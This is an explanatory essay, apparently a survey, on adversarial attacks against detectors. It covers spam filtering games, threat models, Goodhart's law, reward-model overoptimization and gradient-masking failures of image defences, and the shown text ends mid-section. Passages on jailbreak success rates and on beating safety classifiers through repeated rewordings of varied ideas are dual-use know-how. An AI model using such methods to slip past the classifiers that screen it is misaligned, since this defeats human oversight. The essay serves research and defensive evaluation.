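# The arms race between attackers and detectors, and why adversarial tests keep finding new failures

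## Detectors, attackers and how both are measured

A detector is a classifier that gives each input a score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Examples include spam filters, malware scanners, programs that try to identify machine-made images, and safety classifiers that screen the inputs and outputs of AI models for harmful content. An attacker, who may be a person or a program, searches for inputs that the detector gets wrong. The detector's operator then repairs it, and the attacker searches again. Security researchers call this an arms race, and they developed much of the vocabulary for it while working on email.

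A spam filter learns from old mail which words are more common in spam than in ordinary mail. Spammers respond by misspelling those words or adding harmless ones. The filter's owner retrains it on the new messages, and the spammers try something else. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, traces this sequence through the 2000s. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside attached images, which filters that analyzed only words could not detect. Defenders responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, much like the noise in CAPTCHAs, and defenders turned to classifiers trained on the images' appearance. Image spam declined after that, but spammers kept inventing new tricks.

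### Spam filtering as a game

Standard machine learning assumes that the source of the data does not react to the classifier. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues dropped that assumption and treated spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter's owner. Earlier methods handled data that drift over time, but none allowed the drift to depend on the classifier itself, as it does in this game. The spammer gains 20 units for each spam message that gets through and loses one unit for each word added to it, so adding up to twenty words is worthwhile. The penalty reflects the fact that a spammer gains nothing by rewriting a message until it no longer sells the product. The filter's owner gains 1 unit for each message sorted correctly, loses 1 for each spam message that gets through (a miss), and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message that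 the filter flags (a false positive).

The filter in the experiment was a naive Bayes classifier, which treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. Each word raises or lowers the score according to how common it is in spam relative to legitimate mail, and the total gives the odds that the message is spam. The threshold depends on the payoffs. With these payoffs, flagging a message is worthwhile when the odds exceed (1 + penalty) / 2, where the penalty is the loss from one false positive. A penalty of 10 puts the threshold at odds of 5.5 to 1, or a probability of about 85%. A penalty of 1,000 puts it at 99.8%.

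Some legitimate messages score higher than some spam. A lower threshold therefore catches more spam and takes more legitimate mail along with it, while a higher one spares the legitimate mail and lets more spam through. Dalvi and colleagues counted both errors on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list:

| Penalty for a false positive | Probability of spam needed to flag | False positives | Misses, spam untouched | Misses, after senders add words |
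|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 2 | 94 | 481 |
| 100 | 98% | 1 | 124 | 481 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1 | 165 | 481 |

Going from the strictest threshold to the loosest catches 71 more spam messages and misclassifies one more legitimate message. That trade-off looks favorable, but the whole collection has only one or two false positives, too few to measure it reliably.

The right-hand column matters more. When the sender could add up to twenty words that strongly suggest legitimate mail, the filter missed every spam message at all three thresholds. A sender who could only swap words for synonyms still got 408 of the 481 messages past the loosest setting. The original miss rate of about 20% therefore applied only to senders who had not adapted to the filter.

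Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the disguise. For each incoming message, it computes which original spam messages a sender using the best strategy would have turned into this one, adds up their probabilities, and uses the total in place of the ordinary probability that a spam message would look like this. At the loosest setting, misses fell from 481 to 93 and false positives fell from two to none. False positives fell because a competent spammer would have disguised any message the old filter would flag, so such a message is probably innocent if it arrives undisguised.

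This result is good, but the new filter had a large advantage because it knew the sender's costs exactly and the sender had optimised against the old filter. When the game ran for further rounds, with senders fitting a fresh naive Bayes model to the current filter each time, the word-adding version never reached an equilibrium. Senders dropped camouflage words once they became signs of spam, then used them again when they no longer were. The filter's payoff alternated between two values.

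### Threat models

The same spam filter can miss 94 messages or 481, depending on what the sender is allowed to do. A threat model states what is allowed. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define a threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is usually either unfalsifiable or trivially false, because an attacker who may alter anything can always win. Capabilities are easier to handle when split into the changes the attacker may make and the budget for making them.

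Attackers often want a specific kind of error. A spammer wants spam delivered and gains nothing when the filter flags a legitimate email. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) separates attacks that force wrong predictions from those that disrupt a service and those that extract private data. It also separates poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training process, from evasion, where the attacker changes only the input to a trained model, for example by adding words to spam.

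A white-box attacker knows everything about the detector, including its trained parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the detector's output, which may be a score or just a yes or no. Researchers call the cases in between gray-box. Even a black-box attacker has some knowledge of the detector. As Biggio and Roli point out, anyone attacking a malware detector knows that it detects malware, and so has a fair idea of what it was trained on and which features it uses. Such an attacker can also train a substitute model on the real detector's answers and attack the substitute as often as they like.

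Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders should not rely on keeping a detector's design secret. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule that a defender should assume the opponent knows the design, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as a key, provided it is easy to replace and no amount of querying will reveal it. A detector that withstands white-box attackers will also withstand black-box ones, but the reverse is not always true.

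The changes an attacker may make depend on the domain. Malware must still work after it is modified, and spam must still promote its product. In image research, the usual rule is that no pixel may change by more than a small amount. Carlini and colleagues concede that this rule matches real threats poorly, but argue that a system that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

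An attacker's budget may be measured in words, queries or money. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds computing effort, on the reasonable view that a threat model should reflect the resources attacks use in practice.

An attack is static if the attacker fixed it before seeing the defence, as with an item in a published test set. It is adaptive if the attacker designed or optimised it against the particular defence under test. The same attack can be adaptive against one defence and static against another. In the spam experiment, the twenty added words were an adaptive attack on the plain filter but a static attack on the filter that replaced it, so the 93 misses deserve some suspicion.

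Carlini and colleagues regard tests against non-adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility". The inventors of existing attacks tuned them on existing defences, so the attacks may fail against a new defence only because nobody has retuned them. Most published defences against manipulated inputs have turned out weaker than their inventors reported. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, likewise says that a study in its field that tries one fixed manipulation on one fixed defence cannot support a claim of robustness to an attacker who knows the defence.

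### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which the attacker gets the forbidden result. These two measures can give very different rates for the same attack. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a success rate of 1% per attempt. If the attacker gets 392 tries on each target, and a target counts as lost when any try works, the rate per target is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

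The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison of two methods of jailbreaking, which means getting a language model to comply with requests that it should refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined the comparison in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. One method had scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 responses per request to choose from and the second had one. The team then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta, fifty times each and with the randomness of its answers turned up high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The study that supplied the requests had reported 31% for a single try on the same model, though with a different judge of success. Many of the requests were also harmless (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), so neither figure is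 much evidence of how dangerous the model was.

The judge is a further source of error. In most of these studies a program decides whether an answer counts as harmful, which makes the judge a detector too, with misses and false positives of its own. If the true success rate is α, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the case of two models with a true rate of 50% each and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates can still come out at 46% and 60%. That happens, for instance, when TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on one model's answers and 90% and 30% on the other's. The second model looks markedly less safe, and the entire difference lies in the judge.

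*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models or goals, because the rates for a hidden trigger planted during training and a sticker that confuses a camera measure different risks. This problem would remain even if the judge scoring the attacks made no errors.

### Average-case and worst-case error

Write error(x) = 1 when the detector gets input x wrong and 0 when it gets x right, and let E stand for the average over inputs as they naturally occur. Two quantities then matter:

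Average-case error: E[error(x)]

Worst-case error: E[max error(x′)], where the maximum runs over every x′ that the threat model lets the attacker make from x.

The permitted changes include leaving x unchanged, so the worst-case error is never smaller than the average error. Robust accuracy is one minus the worst-case error.

Average-case and worst-case error can differ by almost 100 percentage points. Suppose that every spam message carries a two-digit order number, that these numbers are spread evenly from 00 to 99, and that a filter catches all spam except messages numbered 57. Its average-case error on spam is 1%. If the sender can choose the number, every spam message can carry 57, so the worst-case error is 100%. Finding that number takes one try for a sender who has seen the filter's code and at most 100 tries for one who hasn't.

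With nine digits instead of two, the average-case error drops to one in a billion, but the worst-case error stays at 100%. Random testing is nearly useless against such a flaw. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a one-in-a-billion failure. The longer number helps against a sender limited to a thousand blind guesses, who will almost certainly fail, but not against one who can read the code and needs only one try. The worst-case error shows only whether a bad input exists within the permitted changes. How hard that input is to find depends on the attacker's knowledge and budget, which is another reason to state both.

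The average error is also easier to measure than the worst-case error. A few hundred or a few thousand samples give a decent estimate of the average. Measuring the worst case requires searching all permitted versions of each input, which nobody can do completely for most detectors. Testers run attacks instead. A successful attack proves that an error exists, but a failed attack may have missed one, so the measured figure is a lower bound on the worst-case error.

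The order numbers are a contrived example, but trained classifiers have similar weaknesses. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, posted online in 2017) gave a general method for finding them. The attacker starts with a malicious file, finds the small change that lowers the detector's score fastest, makes it, and repeats, staying within a set distance of the original. Biggio and colleagues advised going well past the threshold, because a defender could catch a file that barely evades detection by moving the threshold slightly. The score is only a proxy for malice, so lowering it while the file stays just as malicious is an example of Goodhart's law. Attackers could easily evade PDF malware detectors this way.

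Later in 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues) reported the same weakness in image-recognition networks and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described the alterations as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". One network in the 2013 experiments misread 1.54% of handwritten digits in fresh test images and none in its training images. Szegedy's team then searched for the smallest change to each training image that would make the network misread it. The changes averaged 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network got every altered image wrong. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors.

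The altered images also fooled networks they had not been made for. A smaller network got 20% of them wrong, though it too had made no errors under the random noise. An attacker with no access to a detector's inner workings can therefore build a similar detector, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the original.

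## What Goodhart's law says about a detector

A spam filter's score tracks spam well until senders start writing their messages to evade it. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, described the same pattern in monetary policy. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Hennessy and Goodhart's *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), a paper on prediction models, keeps that wording. McIntyre (2000), in a note on the law's origins, repeats the usual explanation: financial institutions can easily invent new kinds of asset, so when a central bank restrains one measure of money, business moves outside it. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audits of British universities.

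A detector's operator wants to let harmless inputs through and stop harmful ones, but cannot observe harm directly and so uses the detector's score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator in the same position, who has a goal G but can act only on a proxy M, and permits whatever has an M of at least some cutoff c. The operator fits this description if M is the detector's score with its sign reversed. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between G and M collapse. The paper refines four mechanisms for this effect that Garrabrant had described in an earlier essay, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

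### Four ways a score comes apart from harm

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Anyone who selects on a proxy selects for the goal and also for the difference between proxy and goal. In the simplest model, M = G + noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect when the true value X and the noise Z are independent and normally distributed. For an item whose proxy value is m, the expected true value is

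E[X] + (m − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If a proxy's error has the same variance as the true value, an item that looks two units better than average is on average only one unit better. So some of the inputs a detector scores lowest are harmless, while others score low merely because of error. Lower scores still mean less harm on average, so *Goodhart Taxonomy* rates this effect the most benign of the four it describes. It is unavoidable unless the proxy is exact.

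Extremal Goodhart arises because inputs with extreme scores may differ from those on which anyone observed the link between score and goal. The detector's model may be a simplification that holds only in the observed range, or the relationship itself may change outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the second case with a wind gauge that reads low in winds beyond its design limit, so its readings no longer predict damage as before. The spam filter in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment had learned from undisguised spam, so it extrapolated badly when it scored an advertisement padded with twenty words typical of linguists' mail.

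Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that practising it doesn't make anyone taller. If an operator deleted suspicious words from incoming mail before scoring it, every score would fall, but there would be just as much spam. The problem doesn't arise if the operator only chooses among messages and never alters them.

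In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals causes the metric to stop tracking the regulator's goal. The agent selects its actions knowing that the regulator will later select on the metric. A spammer, for example, looks for messages that sell the product and score low. Manheim and Garrabrant note that such an agent works through the other three mechanisms. The spammer can send many versions until one scores low by chance, move to messages unlike any in the training data, or change a word that is common in spam but doesn't make a message spam.

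### What a 1% miss rate means to someone who can retry

Noise in a detector's scores can alone help an attacker considerably. Suppose harmless inputs have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful inputs have the same distribution but with a mean of 4.65. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless inputs and misses 1% of harmful ones, which is accurate by ordinary standards.

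Consider an attacker who writes n versions of one harmful request, each with an independent 1% chance of passing the detector. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% for 100 versions and 95% for 300. The attacker only needs to be able to reword the request and doesn't need to know anything about the detector.

Repeated attempts make a pass weaker evidence that an input is harmless, even when the detector's error rate per input stays the same. Suppose a detector blocks 1% of harmless inputs and misses 1% of harmful ones. If 10,000 honest users and ten attackers each submit one input, about 9,900 harmless inputs and 0.1 harmful ones get through on average, or one harmful input for every 99,000 harmless ones. If each attacker can try up to 300 times and stops at the first success, about 9.5 harmful inputs get through, or roughly one for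 every 1,040 harmless ones. This makes a pass about 95 times weaker as evidence of harmlessness.

Lowering the threshold to 1.56 cuts the miss rate to 0.1%, so the attacker needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of evading the detector at least once. It also raises the false positive rate from 1% to about 6%.

The weakest assumption here is independence. Rewordings of one request share a topic, a purpose and much of their vocabulary, so a detector that catches one will tend to catch the next. Suppose that half the variance in the scores comes from something that all versions share:

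| Versions tried | Independent scores | Scores with correlation 0.5 | Identical scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 24% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 35% | 1% |

With a correlation of 0.5, a 95% chance takes more than a million versions. But the attacker can also change the idea, and ten versions each of ten unrelated ideas give a chance of about 50%, twice that of a hundred versions of a single idea. A tester therefore learns much less from a thousand paraphrases of one trick than from a thousand unrelated tricks. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than any column in the table, because the later versions are no longer random draws.

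The example also assumes that every version is equally harmful. If some rewordings score low because they ask for less, the attacker gives up some harm to evade the detector. Suppose half the variance among versions reflects real differences in harm. By the formula for regressional Goodhart, a version that scores 2.33, which is 2.32 below the average harmful input, has on average lost 1.16 units of actual harm. Its actual harm is still much closer to that of a typical harmful input than to that of a typical harmless one.

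Finally, failed attempts are recorded. An honest user has a 1% chance of a flag on each input and an attacker has a 99% chance. A rule that closes an account after three flags in a row would close an honest user's account once in a million runs of three inputs, if flags on honest inputs were independent. They aren't independent for, say, a toxicologist whose ordinary questions all resemble harmful ones. Under that rule, an attacker gets an input past the detector on about 3% of accounts and needs 100 accounts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether this stops attackers depends on what an account costs. A rule based on the total number of flags would work badly, since an honest user who submits a thousand inputs gets about ten flags.

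### Overfitting, drift and strategic classification

A detector overfits when it does well on its training examples and worse on fresh ones from the same source. This is also Goodhart's law in a sense, and Gao and colleagues describe it as the special case where the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the goal includes performance beyond it. Overfitting arises when the developer adjusts the detector to fit a fixed set of inputs, and a larger sample or a held-out test set exposes the error. Evasion is different because the attacker adjusts the inputs to a fixed detector. The attacker in the example gets through even though the detector isn't overfitted and its true miss rate on fresh harmful inputs is 1%.

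Natural distribution shift is a change in the inputs that would have happened whatever the detector did. New slang or a new product can raise a filter's error rate without anyone intending it. These changes don't systematically favor inputs the filter gets wrong, whereas an attacker looks for those inputs. If the operator switched detectors, the attacker would change inputs in response, but natural drift would continue as before.

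Strategic classification is closer to the spam game. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school used the number of books to select students, parents could buy books that nobody reads. In the paper's model, one player, Jury, publishes a classifier f that outputs +1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection. The other player, Contestant, can change an input x to y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses y to maximise f(y) − c(x, y). Moving from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so Contestant makes the change only if it costs less than 2.

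Jury can plan for this. Suppose each book costs a family 0.04 units, so that a family will buy at most 49. A school that wants families with more than 100 books should then require 150. Only the intended families will reach that number, though those with 101 to 149 books must waste money on extra ones. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to learn such classifiers when the cost function has a simple form, roughly one function of the new state minus another function of the old one. For general cost functions, even approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable. On review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost model was inaccurate.

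Hennessy and Goodhart reach a similar correction for models that predict a number. If the cost of shifting a feature grows with the square of the shift, people shift each feature in proportion to its weight in the model, so doubling a weight quadruples the error that the shifting adds. If everyone shifts by the same known amount, the statistician can subtract it, and people still bear the cost of manipulation but gain nothing from it. This correction rarely works as well for detectors. Most honest users of a mail system do not edit their messages to get past the filter, so a threshold moved to offset the spammers' edits also flags more honest mail.

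In Hardt and colleagues' model the true property never changes, because Jury's accuracy is measured against the true label of the original input. Real applicants sometimes change it. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) define gaming as a response that changes the prediction but not the true label, and improvement as a response that changes both. Their example is a software company that favors applicants with open-source contributions. This rule produces better engineers if contributing improves their skills, but only more contributions if good engineers merely tend to contribute. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier to encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause the label.

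A spammer can lower a message's spam score by disguising a link to malware, which games the filter, or by removing the link, which makes the message less harmful and the lower score correct. An evaluation that counts every rewritten input that passes as a successful attack will therefore overstate the detector's failure rate unless someone checks that the rewritten inputs are still harmful.

### Selection with no adversary

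Gao and colleagues' main experiment, which had no attacker, studied reward models. These are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use a reward model's scores to train chatbots or to choose among candidate answers. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true, or "gold", score. Smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to imitate it from comparisons it had labelled.

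One way to optimise against such a model is best-of-n: generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. This is the attacker's procedure from the example above, with the sign reversed. The pressure increases with n, and Gao and colleagues measured it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual distribution. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for n = 100. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gain in gold score closely followed

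R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The true score rises, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then falls. At twice that distance the formula puts it back where it started, while the proxy score is still climbing. The team fixed the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself instead of selecting among its answers, gave a similar rise and fall with log d in place of the second d.

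Regressional Goodhart with normal noise cannot produce this decline, because under the formula given earlier, a higher proxy score always means a higher true score on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model may have learned from its training answers that longer answers are better, and selection then favors answers so long that this is no longer true. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the true score fell less under the same optimization pressure. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was little better than chance.

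The experiment's main weakness is that its gold standard was also a model, so the results don't measure any gap between that model and what people want. The experiment also dates from 2022 and used models in the GPT-3 family. Gao and colleagues thought those models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger ones.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as the true score. The reinforcement-learning version of the formula also fitted these results, and a penalty on long answers did not remove the decline. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, set out a version of the theory that does not assume the noise is independent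 of the goal.

How much selection a score can bear depends on the data behind it, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, put a limit on it. They model answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

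where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further selection on the proxy cannot raise the limit. Since K grows like log n, the useful number of candidates grows at most in proportion to the data. The procedure that the team proves will work gets there more slowly, in proportion to √M.

They tested how the best true reward depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward rose with √log M, which increases by a factor of only 1.4 over that range. The fit explained at least 95% of the variation in nearly every setting. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact curve is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

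Developers can reduce the effect. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work that did so by combining several reward models or by scoring uncertain answers lower. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting fresh human labels and training a new reward model at each of k stages would add βd log k to the final true score, provided the coefficients stay the same across stages. These methods don't make a proxy safe under unlimited optimisation. Aouad and colleagues also cite a 2022 result by Skalse and others that, outside trivial cases, optimising a proxy is guaranteed never to work against the goal only if the proxy and the goal rank all possible policies in the same order.

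Goodhart's law implies that a detector can be evaded without anyone intending it. If a writing assistant generates twenty drafts and keeps the one that a machine-text detector scores lowest, its output will drift toward the kinds of machine text the detector misses.

### When the test set becomes the target

Developers also select when they build several versions of a detector, run each on a set of known attacks, and keep the one that misses the fewest. The miss rate on that set is a proxy for the miss rate on future attacks, and it can fail in the same ways as a detector's score.

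If twenty candidate detectors all miss 10% of attacks and each is tested on 200 attacks, chance alone spreads the measured miss rates, with a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. If the candidates' errors are independent, the best of the twenty will show a miss rate of about 6%, four points below its true rate. A second set of attacks can correct this regressional error. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes a held-out test set as a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first's. The second set gives an unbiased estimate only as long as nobody uses it to choose a detector, and a team that checks it after every revision has turned it into another target.

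A second set drawn from the same collection doesn't help with the other mechanisms. If a developer trains the detector on published attacks, it may learn their wording, their formatting or the quirks of the program that produced them. Held-out attacks from the same program share those quirks, so the detector catches them too. Its score then rises on both sets even if it is no better at catching attacks from other sources, which is causal Goodhart applied to the test itself. Attackers can also read a published set and have good reason to avoid the attacks in it, so the set becomes less representative of real attacks as more defenders adopt it.

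Goodhart's law causes more trouble when people are rewarded for the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the "Cobra effect" when a regulator pays people according to a metric and they raise the metric without serving the goal. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. A company that releases a model once its detector blocks 99% of a fixed list of attacks gives its engineers a similar incentive. This can happen without anyone cheating, because engineers fix the failures they can see, and the list determines which ones they see.

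### Is "adversarial" too broad a category?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critique of Garrabrant's essay, objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful. It combines people who exploit a badly designed incentive, people who falsify the information that reaches the regulator, and several other kinds of conflict. The critique adds that this category refers to agents while the others mostly refer to statistics, which makes it hard to show that the four categories are separate and together cover every case. A reply, apparently from Manheim, largely accepts this and argues that every failure involving several agents is also one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

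For detectors, it works fairly well to use "adversarial" for who applies the pressure and "regressional," "extremal" and "causal" for how the score fails. An evaluation should then report both, because knowing only that an attacker beat the detector is little help to the person who has to repair it. If the attacker resampled until the noise was favorable, the operator can limit retries or reduce the noise. If the attacker moved to strange inputs, the operator can collect training data there or flag strangeness itself. If the attacker edited a feature that merely accompanies harm, the operator needs features that the attacker cannot change without giving up the harm. The adversarial label is still useful because an attacker can respond to any of these repairs by switching to whichever route is now easiest, while random noise and natural drift do not respond to repairs.

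According to the same critique, regressional Goodhart is not Goodhart's law. If taller players are better on average, and this remains true among very tall people, then height is still as good a measure as it was before, though an imperfect one. This is a fair point about choosing players, but it is weaker for a detector that allows retries, where a pass loses most of its value as evidence even though the noise stays the same. *Goodhart typology via structure function and randomness* proposes an alternative scheme whose definition separates the two cases. It counts something as a Goodhart failure only if the result falls short of expectations and the person would have acted differently had they known this. A basketball coach would still pick the taller player, whereas an operator who saw the figures for 300 tries would stop allowing that many.

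## Adaptive attacks and why published defences fail

When researchers publish a defence, others write new attacks against it. In image classification, both sides have published their code and results for years, so there is a detailed record of what happens to a defence when the attacks change.

Most of the experiments use MNIST (70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour images of ten kinds of object) or ImageNet (larger photographs). The attacker usually knows everything about the defence and may change each pixel by up to about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change people can hardly see. A better attack can only lower a defence's published robust accuracy.

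### Ten detectors and one objective

By 2017 most attempts to classify altered images correctly had failed, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten such detectors from seven papers. Three added a neural network trained to recognise altered images. Three used principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a sum of patterns ordered by how much natural images vary along each. Two used other statistical tests, and two blurred the image or added randomness to the network.

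Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had believed, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. One had caught 99% of images altered by older, simpler attacks. It caught 81% of images altered by a stronger attack that was not designed to evade it, and it also flagged 28% of natural images. When the attacker knew the detector, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as MNIST.

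One detector worked on MNIST because altered digits had more weight than natural ones on the last principal components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to a feature of MNIST, the blank border around each digit. Natural digits almost never have ink there, but the attacks had left faint grey on it. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border. This is causal Goodhart, since an attacker loses almost nothing by leaving the border alone.

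The stronger attack searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c × loss(x′).

The first term keeps the change small, the loss falls as the classifier moves toward the label the attacker wants, and c sets the balance between them. A detector seems to make this harder, because the image must now fool two models. But the attacker can merge the two. Carlini and Wagner gave the classifier an eleventh class, "altered", with the score

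(D(x) + 1) × (highest score among the ten ordinary classes),

where D(x) is positive when the detector flags the image and negative when it doesn't. As long as the highest ordinary score is positive, "altered" wins exactly when the detector flags the image, and otherwise the classifier's usual answer stands. The attacker now faces a single classifier with eleven classes and runs the usual search for a wrong answer other than the eleventh.

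They tried this on a detector that caught 98% of altered digits when the attack didn't account for it. The merged attack succeeded every time, and the average change, measured as Euclidean distance, rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Keeping the parameters secret didn't help much either. Against a very similar detector, an attacker who trained a substitute on separate images succeeded 98% of the time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers the attacker can adjust, and the detector adds one condition, so it isn't surprising that a small change can usually still fool both the classifier and the detector.

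The attacker has to choose the objective well. One detector ran the network many times with random units switched off and flagged an image if the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner first merged the detector with the classifier as before, but it still caught 60% of the attacks because the merged score was badly scaled for the search. A tester who stopped there would have reported that the detector blocks most adaptive attacks. Carlini and Wagner then searched for an image that a whole sample of the randomised networks would misread in the same way, and this succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the change to the image had to be about five times larger than for an undefended network, though it was still invisible, and they called this detector the only one of the ten they tested that was "not completely broken".

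### Gradient masking

Most attacks on image classifiers follow a slope. The usual one, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

x ← Project(x + α × sign(∇L(x))).

Here L is a loss that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. Its gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. The step size is α, and Project brings the image back within the permitted distance of the original.

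A defence can stop this procedure by making the gradient useless, without removing the classifier's errors, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose the defence rounds every pixel to one of ten levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so the computed gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Without a direction to follow, the attack ends about where it started, and the tester counts the image as safe. The misclassified images remain within the permitted distance, and an attacker who finds them another way can use them.

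Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for it in nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The nine were those whose inventors claimed robustness to white-box attackers without offering a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masking that followed from their design, which the three researchers call obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The masking had three sources, and each has a remedy:

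| Source of the masking | Example | What the attacker does | Accuracy the inventors reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps and rounding | Thermometer encoding | Replaces each jump with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient | 50% | 0% |
| Randomness | Random resizing and padding | Averages the gradient over many random draws | 32.8% | 0% |
| Very long computations | PixelDefend, which replaces an image with a more probable one nearby | Substitutes a simpler function when computing the gradient | 46% | 9% |

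Thermometer encoding is a form of rounding that turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. It was also combined with adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks generated against it, and the combination reportedly kept 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack cut that to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The encoding had weakened the attacks used in training, so the model had learned to resist only weak attacks.

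The inventors of random resizing had considered an attack that covered more of the possible random changes, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues didn't need to cover every case, because averaging over a sample gave a good enough direction for the attack.

Masking often leaves traces in a defence's own results, and Athalye and colleagues list several. An attack that takes one large step may work better than one that takes many small steps, or random guessing may find errors that the gradient attack missed. The attack's success rate may stop rising when larger changes are allowed, or stay below 100% even when the changes are unlimited. An attacker with less information may also do better than one with more. With thermometer encoding, images made to fool a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the inventors' direct attack left it at 80%.

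### A standard set of attacks

Masking can also come from ordinary arithmetic. Attacks commonly use the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is

(p − 1)∇z + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where z and p are the score and probability of the correct class, and the sum runs over the other classes. If the correct class scores 200 higher than every other, each of the others has a probability of at most e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero and p to one, so the whole gradient vanishes. Dividing all the scores by a constant changes none of the classifier's decisions, but it can bring the gradient back.

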